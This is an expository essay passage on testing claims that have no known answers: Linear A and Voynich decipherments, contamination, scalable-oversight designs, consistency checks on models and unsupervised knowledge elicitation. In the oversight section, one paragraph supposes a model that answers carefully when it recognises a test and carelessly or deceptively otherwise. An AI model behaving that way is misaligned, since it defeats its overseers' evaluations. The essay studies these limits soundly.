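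Semitic languages build most of their words around roots of three consonants. Hebrew has 22 consonant letters, which allow 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 possible roots. If 1,500 of these exist, a random sequence of three consonants has a 1,500/10,648 chance of being a real root, or about 14%.

Now allow some flexibility in the spelling. Linear B, whose signs Di Mino and others use as a guide to Linear A, writes *k*, *g* and *kh* with the same signs, and does not distinguish *r* from *l*. If a reader may interpret each of the three consonants in three ways, one written word has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible spellings. If each spelling has an independent 14% chance of matching, the chance that at least one does is

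**1 − (1 − 0.141)²⁷ ≈ 0.98**

A reader with that much freedom would find a root for about 98% of words in any language, including one with no connection to Semitic. An unknown sign has a similar effect. If \*301 can stand for any of the 22 consonants, there are 22 candidate roots for the sanctuary word, and the chance that at least one is a real root is about 96%.

The numbers are illustrative, and the real ones could be lower. The 27 spellings are not independent, because languages avoid certain combinations of consonants. When one spelling matches no root, similar spellings often don't either. A match also needs a suitable meaning. If only one root in ten would make sense in context, the chance per word falls from 98% to about 32%, which would still produce roughly 130 plausible matches in a list of 408 words.

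The choice of *na* raises another difficulty because the version of the prayer in AI Clambake already contains a different sign for *na*, four times. Linear A would therefore need two signs for the same syllable or for two similar-sounding syllables. This is possible, since Linear B has a few such pairs, but the reading depends on this additional assumption.

Historical linguists limit this freedom by looking for *regular sound correspondences* when they claim that two languages are related. In a regular correspondence, a sound in one language matches a particular sound in the other across many words. Hebrew *sh*, for example, regularly corresponds to Arabic *s*, as in *shalom* and *salaam* ("peace") or *lashon* and *lisan* ("tongue"). Linguists would reject a proposal that matched Hebrew *sh* to Arabic *s* in one word, *k* in another and *m* in a third, however well the meanings agreed.

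With no flexibility, a list of 408 random words would contain about 57 matches. If a reader can choose among 27 spellings separately for each word, the number rises to about 401. If the reader must instead choose one of three values for each of ten kinds of consonant and keep to those choices throughout, there are still 59,049 possible sets of rules, but even the best of them would match only about 90 words. Luck would therefore be a very poor explanation for 300 matches in Di Mino's list under one fixed set of rules, but even 400 matches would prove little if the rules changed from word to word.

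A negative control could measure the real rate, which this calculation only estimates. Someone could invent 408 words from Linear A syllables, run Di Mino's scripts on them, and count how many receive a Semitic root with a plausible meaning. They could also run the scripts on the real words with a dictionary of an unrelated language. Earlier scholars have in effect done a loose version of this second test by connecting Linear A with Luwian, Greek and Indo-Iranian languages, and at most one of these proposals can be right.

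Part of Di Mino's case is easier to test. He says his work also identifies the sounds of five Linear B signs that scholars had been unable to read. Linear B records Greek, which scholars know well, so a wrong sound should turn some Greek words into nonsense.

### The Hebrew reading of the Voynich manuscript

The Voynich manuscript is an illustrated fifteenth-century book written in a script that appears nowhere else. *Decoding Anagrammed Texts Written in an Unknown Language and Script*, published in 2016 by the computer scientists Bradley Hauer and Grzegorz Kondrak, suggested that the text was Hebrew. Their program for identifying the language behind a substitution cipher was right 97% of the time on samples from 380 languages. When they ran it on the Voynich text, it ranked Hebrew first.

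That accuracy applies to texts that do encode one of the 380 languages. The program ranks the languages by how well they fit, so one always ranks first, even if the input is gibberish. To interpret the Hebrew result, we would need to know how high the top language scores on meaningless text that resembles the manuscript. If such text regularly produced top scores as high as Hebrew's, the ranking would be no evidence that the book contains Hebrew.

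To turn the text into words, Hauer and Kondrak assumed that the scribe had left out the vowels and rearranged the letters within each word. Both assumptions have some historical basis, because Hebrew is normally written without most of its vowels and medieval writers did use anagrams. Kondrak later said that more than 80% of the resulting words appeared in a Hebrew dictionary. But allowing anagrams makes chance matches much more likely. Three different consonants can be arranged in six orders, and if each order has the same 14% chance of being a real root, about 60% of random triples would form a root in at least one order. Longer words have many more possible orders. The search also chose the letter values that produced the most plausible Hebrew, which would further raise the share of words found in a dictionary.

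After a few spelling corrections, Google Translate gave a version of the first sentence that began "She made recommendations to the priest". A Hebrew speaker had judged the uncorrected sentence not quite coherent. A readable translation is weak evidence that the source text makes sense, because translation programs are built to produce fluent text and will often turn a string of loosely related words into a sentence. A control would be to pick Hebrew words at random, allow the same number of corrections, and see how often Google Translate returns something equally readable.

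Hauer and Kondrak were more cautious than much of the later press coverage. They wrote that their results might be clues to a Hebrew original, or might only show that anagramming and language models can find words in any text. Running the complete procedure on scrambled Voynich text, and again with other languages that leave out vowels, would help decide between these explanations.

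## Trying the method first on problems with known answers

Researchers use a known-answer test to learn whether a method would find the right reading where one exists. A negative control cannot show this, because it only tests whether the method finds readings where none exist. In a known-answer test, researchers score the method on a solved problem that resembles the unsolved one, then argue that it would do about as well on the unsolved one.

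Scoring a method on problems with known answers is routine. It is harder to argue that the method will also work on the unsolved problem, which nobody can check directly without the missing answers. *Neural Representation Learning for Scribal Hands of Linear B* (2021), a study of how scribes varied the shapes of signs, argues that it makes sense to try its methods on Linear B before a script about which less is settled. One such script is Cypro-Minoan, from Bronze Age Cyprus. Scholars still disagree about its sign list and how many languages it records. A method could do very well on Linear B, where the sign list is mostly settled, and then fail on Cypro-Minoan because it started from the wrong list.

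Suppose a decipherment program gets 66% of words right when the lost language has a close known relative, and none right otherwise. If there is a one-in-ten chance that Linear A has such a relative, the program should on average get 6.6% of Linear A words right. That average is misleading, because the program will probably get either about two-thirds of the words right or none, with none being nine times as likely. Testing it on thousands more words from solved scripts would make the 66% estimate more precise, but wouldn't change the one-in-ten chance of a close relative.

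### Scripts that scholars can already read

*Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) tested a neural network on two scripts that had already been deciphered: Linear B and Ugaritic, the script of an ancient Semitic language closely related to Hebrew. The system looks for *cognates*, words in two languages that descend from the same ancestor. It starts with a list of words in the lost script and a list from a known relative, Hebrew for Ugaritic and Greek for Linear B. The network learns to predict the spelling of each lost word's cognate. A matching procedure then pairs words from the two lists to minimize the total mismatch in spelling, and the system retrains the network on the new pairs and repeats the cycle.

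When every Ugaritic word on the list had a Hebrew cognate, the system identified 93.5% of the pairs. With many unpaired words in both lists, as in a real decipherment, it identified 65.9%, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier system. On Linear B, it scored 84.7% with a full list of Greek cognates and 67.3% when the Greek list contained only the names of people, gods and places. Those names had helped scholars decipher many of the signs originally.

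Those were the first automatic results on Linear B, and other systems have since improved on them. Tamburini (2025), in *On automatic decipherment of lost ancient scripts relying on combinatorial optimisation*, reports better cognate identification than earlier systems on the established test sets and on three new ones. The method searches directly for the best pairing of signs and allows one sign to match several others or none.

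All these tests are easier than reading Linear A would be. Luo and colleagues told the system to compare Linear B with Greek, a connection that had surprised everyone when it was discovered. Ventris himself had expected the language to be related to Etruscan until shortly before he found that it was Greek. Luo and colleagues also took their Linear B words from a published lexicon and removed some with uncertain translations. The system was therefore not tested on the words that scholars had been unable to translate, which are probably among the hardest.

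A subtler problem is that Luo and colleagues tuned the system for each script. For instance, they relaxed the rule that each word has one partner because this gave better results on Ugaritic. Someone working on Linear A would have no score to check whether such an adjustment had helped. The results also depend heavily on design choices. Removing the part that encourages letters to stay in the same order cut the score on Ugaritic from 65.9% to zero, and removing the matching procedure instead cut it to 8.6%. A decipherer working on an unread script could easily make a similar design mistake and still get a full list of proposed cognates.

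A more informative test makes the solved problem gradually harder until it resembles the unsolved one. *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (Luo, Hartmann and colleagues, 2020) did this with Gothic, an extinct Germanic language that scholars can read. The tests varied how many word breaks the system was given and how closely the comparison language was related to Gothic. The table shows how often the right match was among the system's ten highest-ranked candidates when it was given no initial information about how the letters sounded.

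| Comparison language | No word breaks marked | Half marked | Three-quarters marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-Germanic | 82% | 75% | 76% |
| Old Norse | 21% | 39% | 44% |
| Old English | 5% | 17% | 25% |

The system hardly needed the word breaks when it worked from the closest relative, but it mostly failed with Old English, which is still a Germanic language. Linear A may well have no known relative even that close, so the bottom row is a better guide than the top one to how the system would do on it.

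The top row also makes the method look better than it should because the comparison list already contained some information about the answer. Nobody ever wrote down Proto-Germanic, so linguists reconstructed it from its descendants, and Gothic was one of the most important. For all three languages, Luo and colleagues used only words that had a match in the Gothic text, whereas most words in an ordinary dictionary would have none.

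The 2020 system also estimated which known language is closest to the lost one, by checking how much of the text it could match and how confidently. It identified the right relatives for Ugaritic and Gothic. Luo and colleagues then applied it to Iberian, a language of ancient Spain whose inscriptions scholars can pronounce but not understand. No language stood out clearly as a relative, not even Basque, which scholars have often proposed.

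The estimate can suggest that a language has no close relative, and the researchers sensibly tried it first on scripts whose relatives they knew. But they tried only two, and an indicator that worked on only half of all scripts would still get both right a quarter of the time. The thousands of words in each test do not help much, because they share one language, one comparison list and one set of design choices.

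Iberian also has a few known answers to test against. A Roman bronze tablet records a grant of citizenship to Iberian soldiers, and its Latin spellings of their names helped scholars identify names in Iberian inscriptions. Given a list of 64 Latin name stems, the system included the right match in its ten best guesses 60% of the time without information about how the letters sound, and 75% of the time with it. Ten stems picked at random would include the right one only 16% of the time. Because these tests use real Iberian texts, they don't depend on Gothic resembling Iberian. But a name sounds much the same in both languages, while the Iberian word for "sheep" may not resemble the Latin one at all. The scores are therefore good evidence that the system can match sounds, but very little evidence that it could recover meanings.

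The test problem must also have about as much text as the real one. Long Now's *The Codes AI Can't Crack* points out that AI models have restored damaged texts in ancient Greek, which has tens of thousands of inscriptions, and in cuneiform, which has hundreds of thousands. Unread scripts have thousands at most, and sometimes hundreds. The Ugaritic test used 7,353 different words, nearly as many as there are individual signs in all the surviving Linear A texts. Researchers could cut the Ugaritic material to the size of the Linear A corpus, keep mostly lists and accounts, and withhold Hebrew. If the system still worked, its score would be much stronger evidence of how it would perform on Linear A.

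### Toddlers in place of whales

Researchers who study animal calls have few solved problems on which to test their methods, so Mor Taub, Yossi Yovel and colleagues used recordings of toddlers who could not yet fully speak. Their study, *The challenge of decoding animal communication using AI* (*Current Biology*, 2026), included sounds from three contexts: distress, calls for their mother or father, and requests for food. Adults know at least roughly what such sounds mean, so the researchers had partial answers to check against.

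Hayadan's *״היי עטלף, מה אמרת הרגע?״* (2026), a report on an Israeli science news site, describes a comparison of a conventional acoustic method with two neural networks, one trained on animal sounds and the other on adult speech. The networks did better than the conventional method, but the way they grouped the sounds did not consistently match the three contexts. They sometimes put sounds with different messages together or separated sounds with the same message. They also did not detect the growing urgency over a series of calls.

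Code from the laboratory of Yoav Ram, one of the study's authors, shows how such a comparison can work. yoavram-lab's *VoxSpace* appears to belong to the same project, although it lists three networks and four contexts. It uses each network to turn a recording into a list of 768 numbers, and then measures how far apart the recordings are. One of its measures is the *silhouette score*:

**s = (b − a) / max(a, b)**

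Here *a* is a sound's average distance from other sounds in its own category, and *b* is its average distance from sounds in the nearest other category. A score near 1 means the categories are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. If a cry of distress is on average 4 units from other cries of distress and 5 from requests for food, its score is only 0.2.

The code also runs adult speech through the same steps. According to its documentation, the later layers of a network are expected to separate adult speech much better than the earlier ones, but to separate toddler sounds only slightly better or no better. Without this comparison, a poor score for toddlers could mean that the measurement does not work.

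We can learn more from a failure in this kind of test than from a success. Many researchers sort animal calls by acoustic similarity and hope that each group will have its own meaning. This assumes that physically similar sounds also seem similar to the animal that hears them, which Yovel warns may be fundamentally wrong in the summary of his talk *From Cacophony to Communication* (2026). The toddler study provides a counterexample from our own species. Anyone who treats groups of whale codas as units of meaning now has to give a reason to think that whales differ from toddlers in this respect.

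One possible reason is that codas are stereotyped, so their form may be tied to their use more closely than a toddler's cry is. Parents also rely on the situation to work out what a child wants, so the sound alone may not contain enough information for any acoustic method to succeed. The sample was small, and Hayadan stresses that the study does not prove AI will never decipher animal calls.

Even if the networks had sorted the toddlers' sounds perfectly, that would have been only weak evidence that they could do the same for whales. One network had learned from human speech and human listeners supplied the answer key, and neither advantage exists for sperm whales.

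### Hiding the answer from a model that has already read it

Luo and colleagues' systems learned only from the word lists they received. A large language model's training data includes books and articles about how Ventris deciphered Linear B, so when tested on a Linear B tablet, the model may reproduce the answer from that data. AI researchers call it *contamination* when the training data already contains the test problems or their solutions. Contamination makes the best-known decipherments nearly useless for testing the AI models that people now use on the Indus script and Linear A.

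One remedy is to disguise a known language. *Rashid* (2026) enciphers ordinary languages so that a language model has to treat them as new. The study tested whether a model could identify or decipher the originals, using 150 enciphered passages in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish. For four of the five languages, the model consistently guessed that the hidden language was English. Its attempts to decipher the passages scored below 5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the correct text. The study concludes that any success the model had with a disguised language came from the examples it was given.

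That conclusion applies only to the model tested. A passage longer than the cipher's unicity distance usually contains enough information to break the cipher. The model that solved the Napoleonic message of 1809 might well recognise enciphered French and then rely on memorised material. Testers would have to repeat the check for each new model and use harder ciphers as models improve.

A disguise can also make the test harder than the real problem. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can work out features of a language from samples of text. For languages in the Latin alphabet, enciphering the text lowered accuracy by 15.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 14.5 for Qwen3.6. But accuracy still fell by 8.1 and 7.5 points on 15 languages that none of the models could identify and about which they had little to recall.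 The difference suggests that only about seven points of each model's overall drop came from lost recall. The rest may reflect the difficulty of processing enciphered text, or the loss of clues to a language's family in its word forms. A real unread script would have no added cipher, so a low score on such a test may understate what a model could do.

Invented languages avoid the problem of recall if they are unpublished, and Paradise and colleagues tried their shuffle test on some of them as well as on human languages. But people who invent a language tend to borrow from the ones they know, so an invented language may be more like English than whale calls are.

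### Models that stop at a date in the past

Researchers can create a known-answer test for scientific hypotheses by training a model only on material from before a certain date and asking it to make a discovery that came later. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

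This test is attractive because its judges know more than the experts of the time did. In 1911 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicts, and many thought unseen dust near the Sun was the cause. Einstein's own calculation from that year gave only half the bending of starlight that his finished theory would predict. A physicist in 1911 could not have told which of these ideas to trust, just as no specialist today can tell whether the proposed enzyme drives liver scarring. We now know the answer to the 1911 problem, so we could count how many wrong theories the model also produced and check how confident it was in each.

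That count matters more than whether general relativity appears somewhere in the output. Finding general relativity among 500 proposed theories would be remarkable, but almost all of them would be wrong, as with the 500 disease mechanisms. If the model proposes only three theories and ranks general relativity first, its judgement deserves much more trust. Researchers could also use the wrong theories to test other checks, for example by measuring what fraction of them pass a consistency check, which is otherwise unknown.

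Contamination is hard to rule out here as well. A scan of an 1890 book may include a modern introduction, and a digital archive may give a 1920 article the wrong date. The person who writes the question can also leak the answer. Asking a model whose training data ends in 1911 whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time would give it most of the theory. Even choosing to ask about gravity, rather than one of the many puzzles of the day that led nowhere, reveals which problem led to a discovery.

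Even a perfectly clean test would score a different system from the one whose claims we want to judge. People had written far less by 1911 than they have by now, and much of it was never digitized. A model trained only on that material would probably be weaker than a current one, so its failure would not show that current models cannot make discoveries. Its success would be impressive evidence that a training method can produce discoveries in physics, where a few equations can explain many measurements. But liver disease involves thousands of interacting parts, and a model might be good at one kind of problem and poor at the other. Many small discoveries from many fields and cutoff dates would make a better test than one famous discovery.

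### Rehearsing the oversight of stronger models

Researchers on scalable oversight cannot yet test their methods on questions that no human can answer, because they could not score the results. Instead, they imitate the situation with questions that experts can answer and non-experts cannot. This design, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts.

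The non-experts use some oversight method to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the results at the end. In the version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), the experts compare the model with one trained under their own careful supervision. A smaller gap between the two models means a better oversight method.

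In that paper, Samuel Bowman and colleagues also ran a first experiment on two sets of hard questions. People without the relevant knowledge talked to an unreliable chatbot and then chose an answer. On both sets, they were right about ten percentage points more often than the chatbot alone, and they did better than people without its help. But as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, other researchers have found that the benefit of combining people with AI depends heavily on the task.

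More recent work has moved from exam questions to open-ended tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) considers users who want software but cannot fully specify it or check the result. The users guide a model as it writes a requirements document, which is then evaluated by an expert who took no part in writing it. This is closer to how people use AI, although a software expert can still recognise a good requirements document.

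The argument that a method tested on problems with known answers will transfer to other problems is weakest when no human understands the answer. In a sandwiching experiment, human experts already understand the material and have explained it in writing, so the chatbot can repeat explanations that helped earlier learners. A model that found a pattern in whale codas that no human had noticed might have no such explanation to repeat. Success with novices and experts shows that the method can help people learn what others already understand, but leaves open whether it would help them judge something nobody understands.

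*Weak-to-strong generalisation* replaces the non-expert with a weaker AI model. Researchers first train the weak model on correct answers, then use its imperfect answers as labels for training a stronger model. If the strong model only copied its teacher, it would learn the mistakes too. The hope is that it will use what it already knows to do better. Researchers score the result by the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

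**recovered gap = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)**

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, then measured how much of the gap it recovered between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On standard language tasks, it typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the training encouraged it to keep its own answers where they conflicted with the labels. It recovered much less when it had to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer. Good results on one kind of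 task therefore did not guarantee good results on another, even when both had known answers.

Burns and colleagues also give two reasons their experiment may be easier than the future problem. GPT-4's training data already included human writing on the tasks, so the weak labels may only have brought out what it had learned from people. A strong model may also find human mistakes easier to imitate than GPT-2's, because it has seen so much human writing. If so, a model supervised by people would be more likely to copy their errors than to correct them.

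Theory has since made some of the conditions clearer. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and finds that they depend mainly on the quality of the weak teacher and on what the training rewards. Too much training on weak labels leads the student to copy their mistakes. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree:

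**student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement**

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. This result is attractive because researchers can measure disagreement without knowing any correct answers, but it depends on the assumptions. A student that answered at random would also disagree with its teacher, and would usually be worse. In the whale problem, people's guesses about a coda's meaning may be no better than chance, so there may be no competent teacher to start from, and nobody could show that the assumptions hold.

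*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) studies a different case, in which people can reliably supervise easy tasks but cannot supervise hard ones at all. It trains models on easier mathematics problems and tests them on harder ones, which at least shows how scores change as difficulty rises. If accuracy falls steadily with each level of difficulty, researchers can roughly estimate it for the next level. That estimate is much less reliable when the next problem is of a different kind, such as working out what a coda means instead of solving a harder equation.

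All these designs also depend on a model behaving the same way whether or not anyone can check its answer. A model that recognises tests could answer carefully on questions with known answers and carelessly, or even deceptively, on the rest. Mixing solved problems with unsolved ones would make this harder, but only if the model could not tell them apart. Scholars can read Linear B and have written a great deal about it, so a capable model would have little trouble distinguishing it from the undeciphered Linear A.

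## Checking a model's answers against one another

Known-answer tests require investigators to assume that a model's performance on one set of questions carries over to another. Consistency checks avoid this assumption because they compare the model's answers with one another, so investigators can run them directly on questions nobody can answer.

Fluri and colleagues put the idea in a general form. An investigator needs two conditions that people can verify, P for the questions and Q for the answers:

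**if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds for the questions, Q(y₁, y₂, …) must hold for their true answers**

The investigator then searches for questions that satisfy P where the model's answers violate Q. Suppose that before the 2026 World Cup, a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win without getting through the group stage, so the investigator could tell that at least one of those forecasts was wrong without waiting for the results.

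Checking a model's answers against one another can show that at least one is wrong, but it can't show that any is right, because false answers can also be consistent. For example, a program could assign each whale coda a random English sentence, store the pairs in a table and return the same translation every time. It would pass any test that repeated the same recordings, even if all its translations were wrong.

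### Chess, forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position should not affect its rating. For instance, if a board has no pawns and neither king can castle, rotating it makes no difference to who should win. The table shows how often the rating changed by more than a given amount.

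| Change that should not matter | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The first row looks worse partly because the researchers applied seven rotations or reflections to each position and kept the largest difference, so each position had seven chances to produce a failure. Large failures were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

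Giving the engine eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produce the biggest discrepancies, found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Finding no failures in random positions is therefore weak evidence about positions that someone has chosen to make the engine fail.

The second task was forecasting. The next table gives the share of checks on which two OpenAI models, both now long out of date, broke a rule by more than a set threshold.

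| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast alone | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), since both are the chance that A and B happen together. GPT-4 scored very poorly on that row, where a smaller mismatch counted as a failure. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the mismatch before comparing it with 0.2, so a mismatch of 0.04 was enough to fail, compared with 0.2 on the first two rows.

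Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations on reworded questions, based on a test in which the researchers asked exactly the same question four times. They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Failures on the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and results on Bayes' rule did not improve. Fixing one kind of inconsistency apparently did not give the model a more consistent view of the world.

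For the third task, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, given their criminal records. The researchers then made each record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. The failure rate was much lower than in forecasting, probably because a bail record has only a few features and a model can apply a simple rule to them. But a model could pass every check with a bad rule, such as refusing bail to everybody.

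A different model predicted whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact flipped only borderline predictions. Rewording the fact that carried the most weight inside the model flipped half of its "no violation" predictions and 7% of its "violation" predictions. Finding that fact required access to the model's internal workings.

### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

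The rule for an event and its opposite is

**P(A) + P(not A) = 1**

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 0.6 probability of passing and a 0.6 probability of not passing, and is willing to bet at those odds. The forecaster will then pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes, and $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bettor can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one will pay out, so the bettor hands over $1 and keeps $0.20 whether or not the bill passes. If the forecaster had given each outcome a probability of 0.4, the bettor could have bought both tickets for $0.80 and collected $1.

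Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this guaranteed profit, known as *arbitrage*, into a measure of inconsistency. They imagine the forecaster running an automated betting market whose payoffs depend on the logarithm of the price. For a forecast p of an event and q of its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

**V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))**

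If a model gives an event a 0.6 chance of happening and a 0.6 chance of not happening, the two forecasts get an inconsistency score of 0.041. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which is the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for a failed check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057. The higher score makes sense because the first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, eleven times the 1% chance in the second.

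A common unit makes it possible to combine different rules, and Paleka and colleagues used ten. One is that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. If a bill has a 50% chance of passing and, once passed, a 40% chance of surviving in court, the forecast that it will do both must be 20%.

By this measure, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed 58% of the event-and-opposite checks on questions from prediction markets and 52% on questions drawn from news articles. For mid-range forecasts, the threshold for failure was about twice as strict as the one used for GPT-4, so these rates don't show that o1-mini was less consistent.

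### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

The outcomes of forecasts eventually become known, so Paleka and colleagues could test whether consistency had predicted accuracy. They ran eight language models, with and without written-out reasoning, on questions that resolved before September 2024 and concerned events after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

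The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score. A value near 1 means more inconsistent forecasters were reliably less accurate.

| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two events, one conditional on the other | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Three events in a conditional chain | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
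| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rules did well on both sets of questions, so their values probably weren't the highest of the ten just by luck. The event-and-opposite rule, which is the easiest to explain and to bet on, was useless or worse on the news questions.

Some of the correlation arises because stronger models are better at everything. Paleka and colleagues checked this by comparing Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency correlated somewhat more strongly with Brier scores, though with so few forecasters the difference could be chance. The correlation is also calculated across whole forecasters, so it can help someone choose between two models but not decide which of the chosen model's forecasts to believe.

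The link between consistency and accuracy weakened when the researchers aimed for consistency directly. They built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to make them consistent with one another. This made its forecasts more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably make them more consistent under other rules or more accurate.

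If a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a bill will pass and 0.6 that it won't, changing both forecasts to 0.5 removes the contradiction but improves accuracy only slightly. Whether or not the bill passes, the total squared error falls from 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Most of the error came from not knowing whether the bill would pass, which logic alone can't settle. If the bill does pass, the forecast that it would pass has become less accurate. A forecaster that gives 50% for everything would pass the checks for opposites and rewordings even if it knew nothing about the questions.

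At first, long-range forecasts can only be tested for consistency. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test whether consistency still correlates with accuracy over several years.

### Asking again in different words

The simplest check is to ask a model the same thing more than once, and current models still fail it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants.

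Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions were also harder for AI than ordinary easy questions, since each family started from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. Still, a 97% score on a single try makes a model sound more dependable than it is.

Kelly and colleagues had an answer key, so they could detect both inconsistent answers and consistently wrong ones. Without a key, someone could repeat a question and notice that a model counted four mugs on one try and five on the next, but would miss the error if it wrongly counted five every time. The errors that matter most in interpreting an undeciphered script or a whale call may well be consistent ones.

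### Finding what a model knows without labels

Some researchers have tried to use consistency to extract correct answers from a model, not just to catch wrong ones. A language model may contain information that it doesn't reliably put into its answers, for instance because it imitates common misconceptions in its training data. Training it to report that information normally requires examples that people have labeled true or false, but nobody can supply those labels for questions beyond human knowledge.

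Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, assumes that a model represents truth somewhere in its *activations*, the numbers its network computes while processing text, and that this representation obeys the rules of probability. It works in four steps:

1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
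2. Run the model on both and record its activations.
3. Adjust the activations to remove the obvious difference that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No".
4. Train a *probe*, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, to make the following loss as small as possible.

**loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²**

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probe's outputs for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term penalises a pair that doesn't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every text, which would make the first term zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

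In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions fits these constraints, although the hope had been that few features other than truth would. For example, a probe could track whether a question has an even number of letters. It would output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. Each pair adds up to 1 and each answer is fully confident, so the loss is zero.

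Requiring exactly one true text in each pair still leaves too many possibilities to identify the correct answers. A hundred questions give 200 texts, which someone could mark true or false in 2²⁰⁰ ways. The requirement reduces these to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and only one of them is correct. Adding questions doesn't help, because each new pair doubles the number of ways that remain.

The proof doesn't rule out that a probe usually finds truth, because a probe is a simple formula and may be unable to express most of those 10³⁰ patterns. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on movie reviews that it could sort into positive and negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word instead. When they added a sentence giving the opinion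 of a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

Evidence also suggests that the consistency rule contributed little to the method's performance. A standard statistical technique that looks for the largest difference between paired texts is about 97% to 98% as effective without using the rule. Both methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent, which is sometimes truth and sometimes what a person in the text believes. A probe run on statements about the Indus script could easily pick out what most scholars think and report it as the model's own knowledge.

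### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It gives every candidate set a score:

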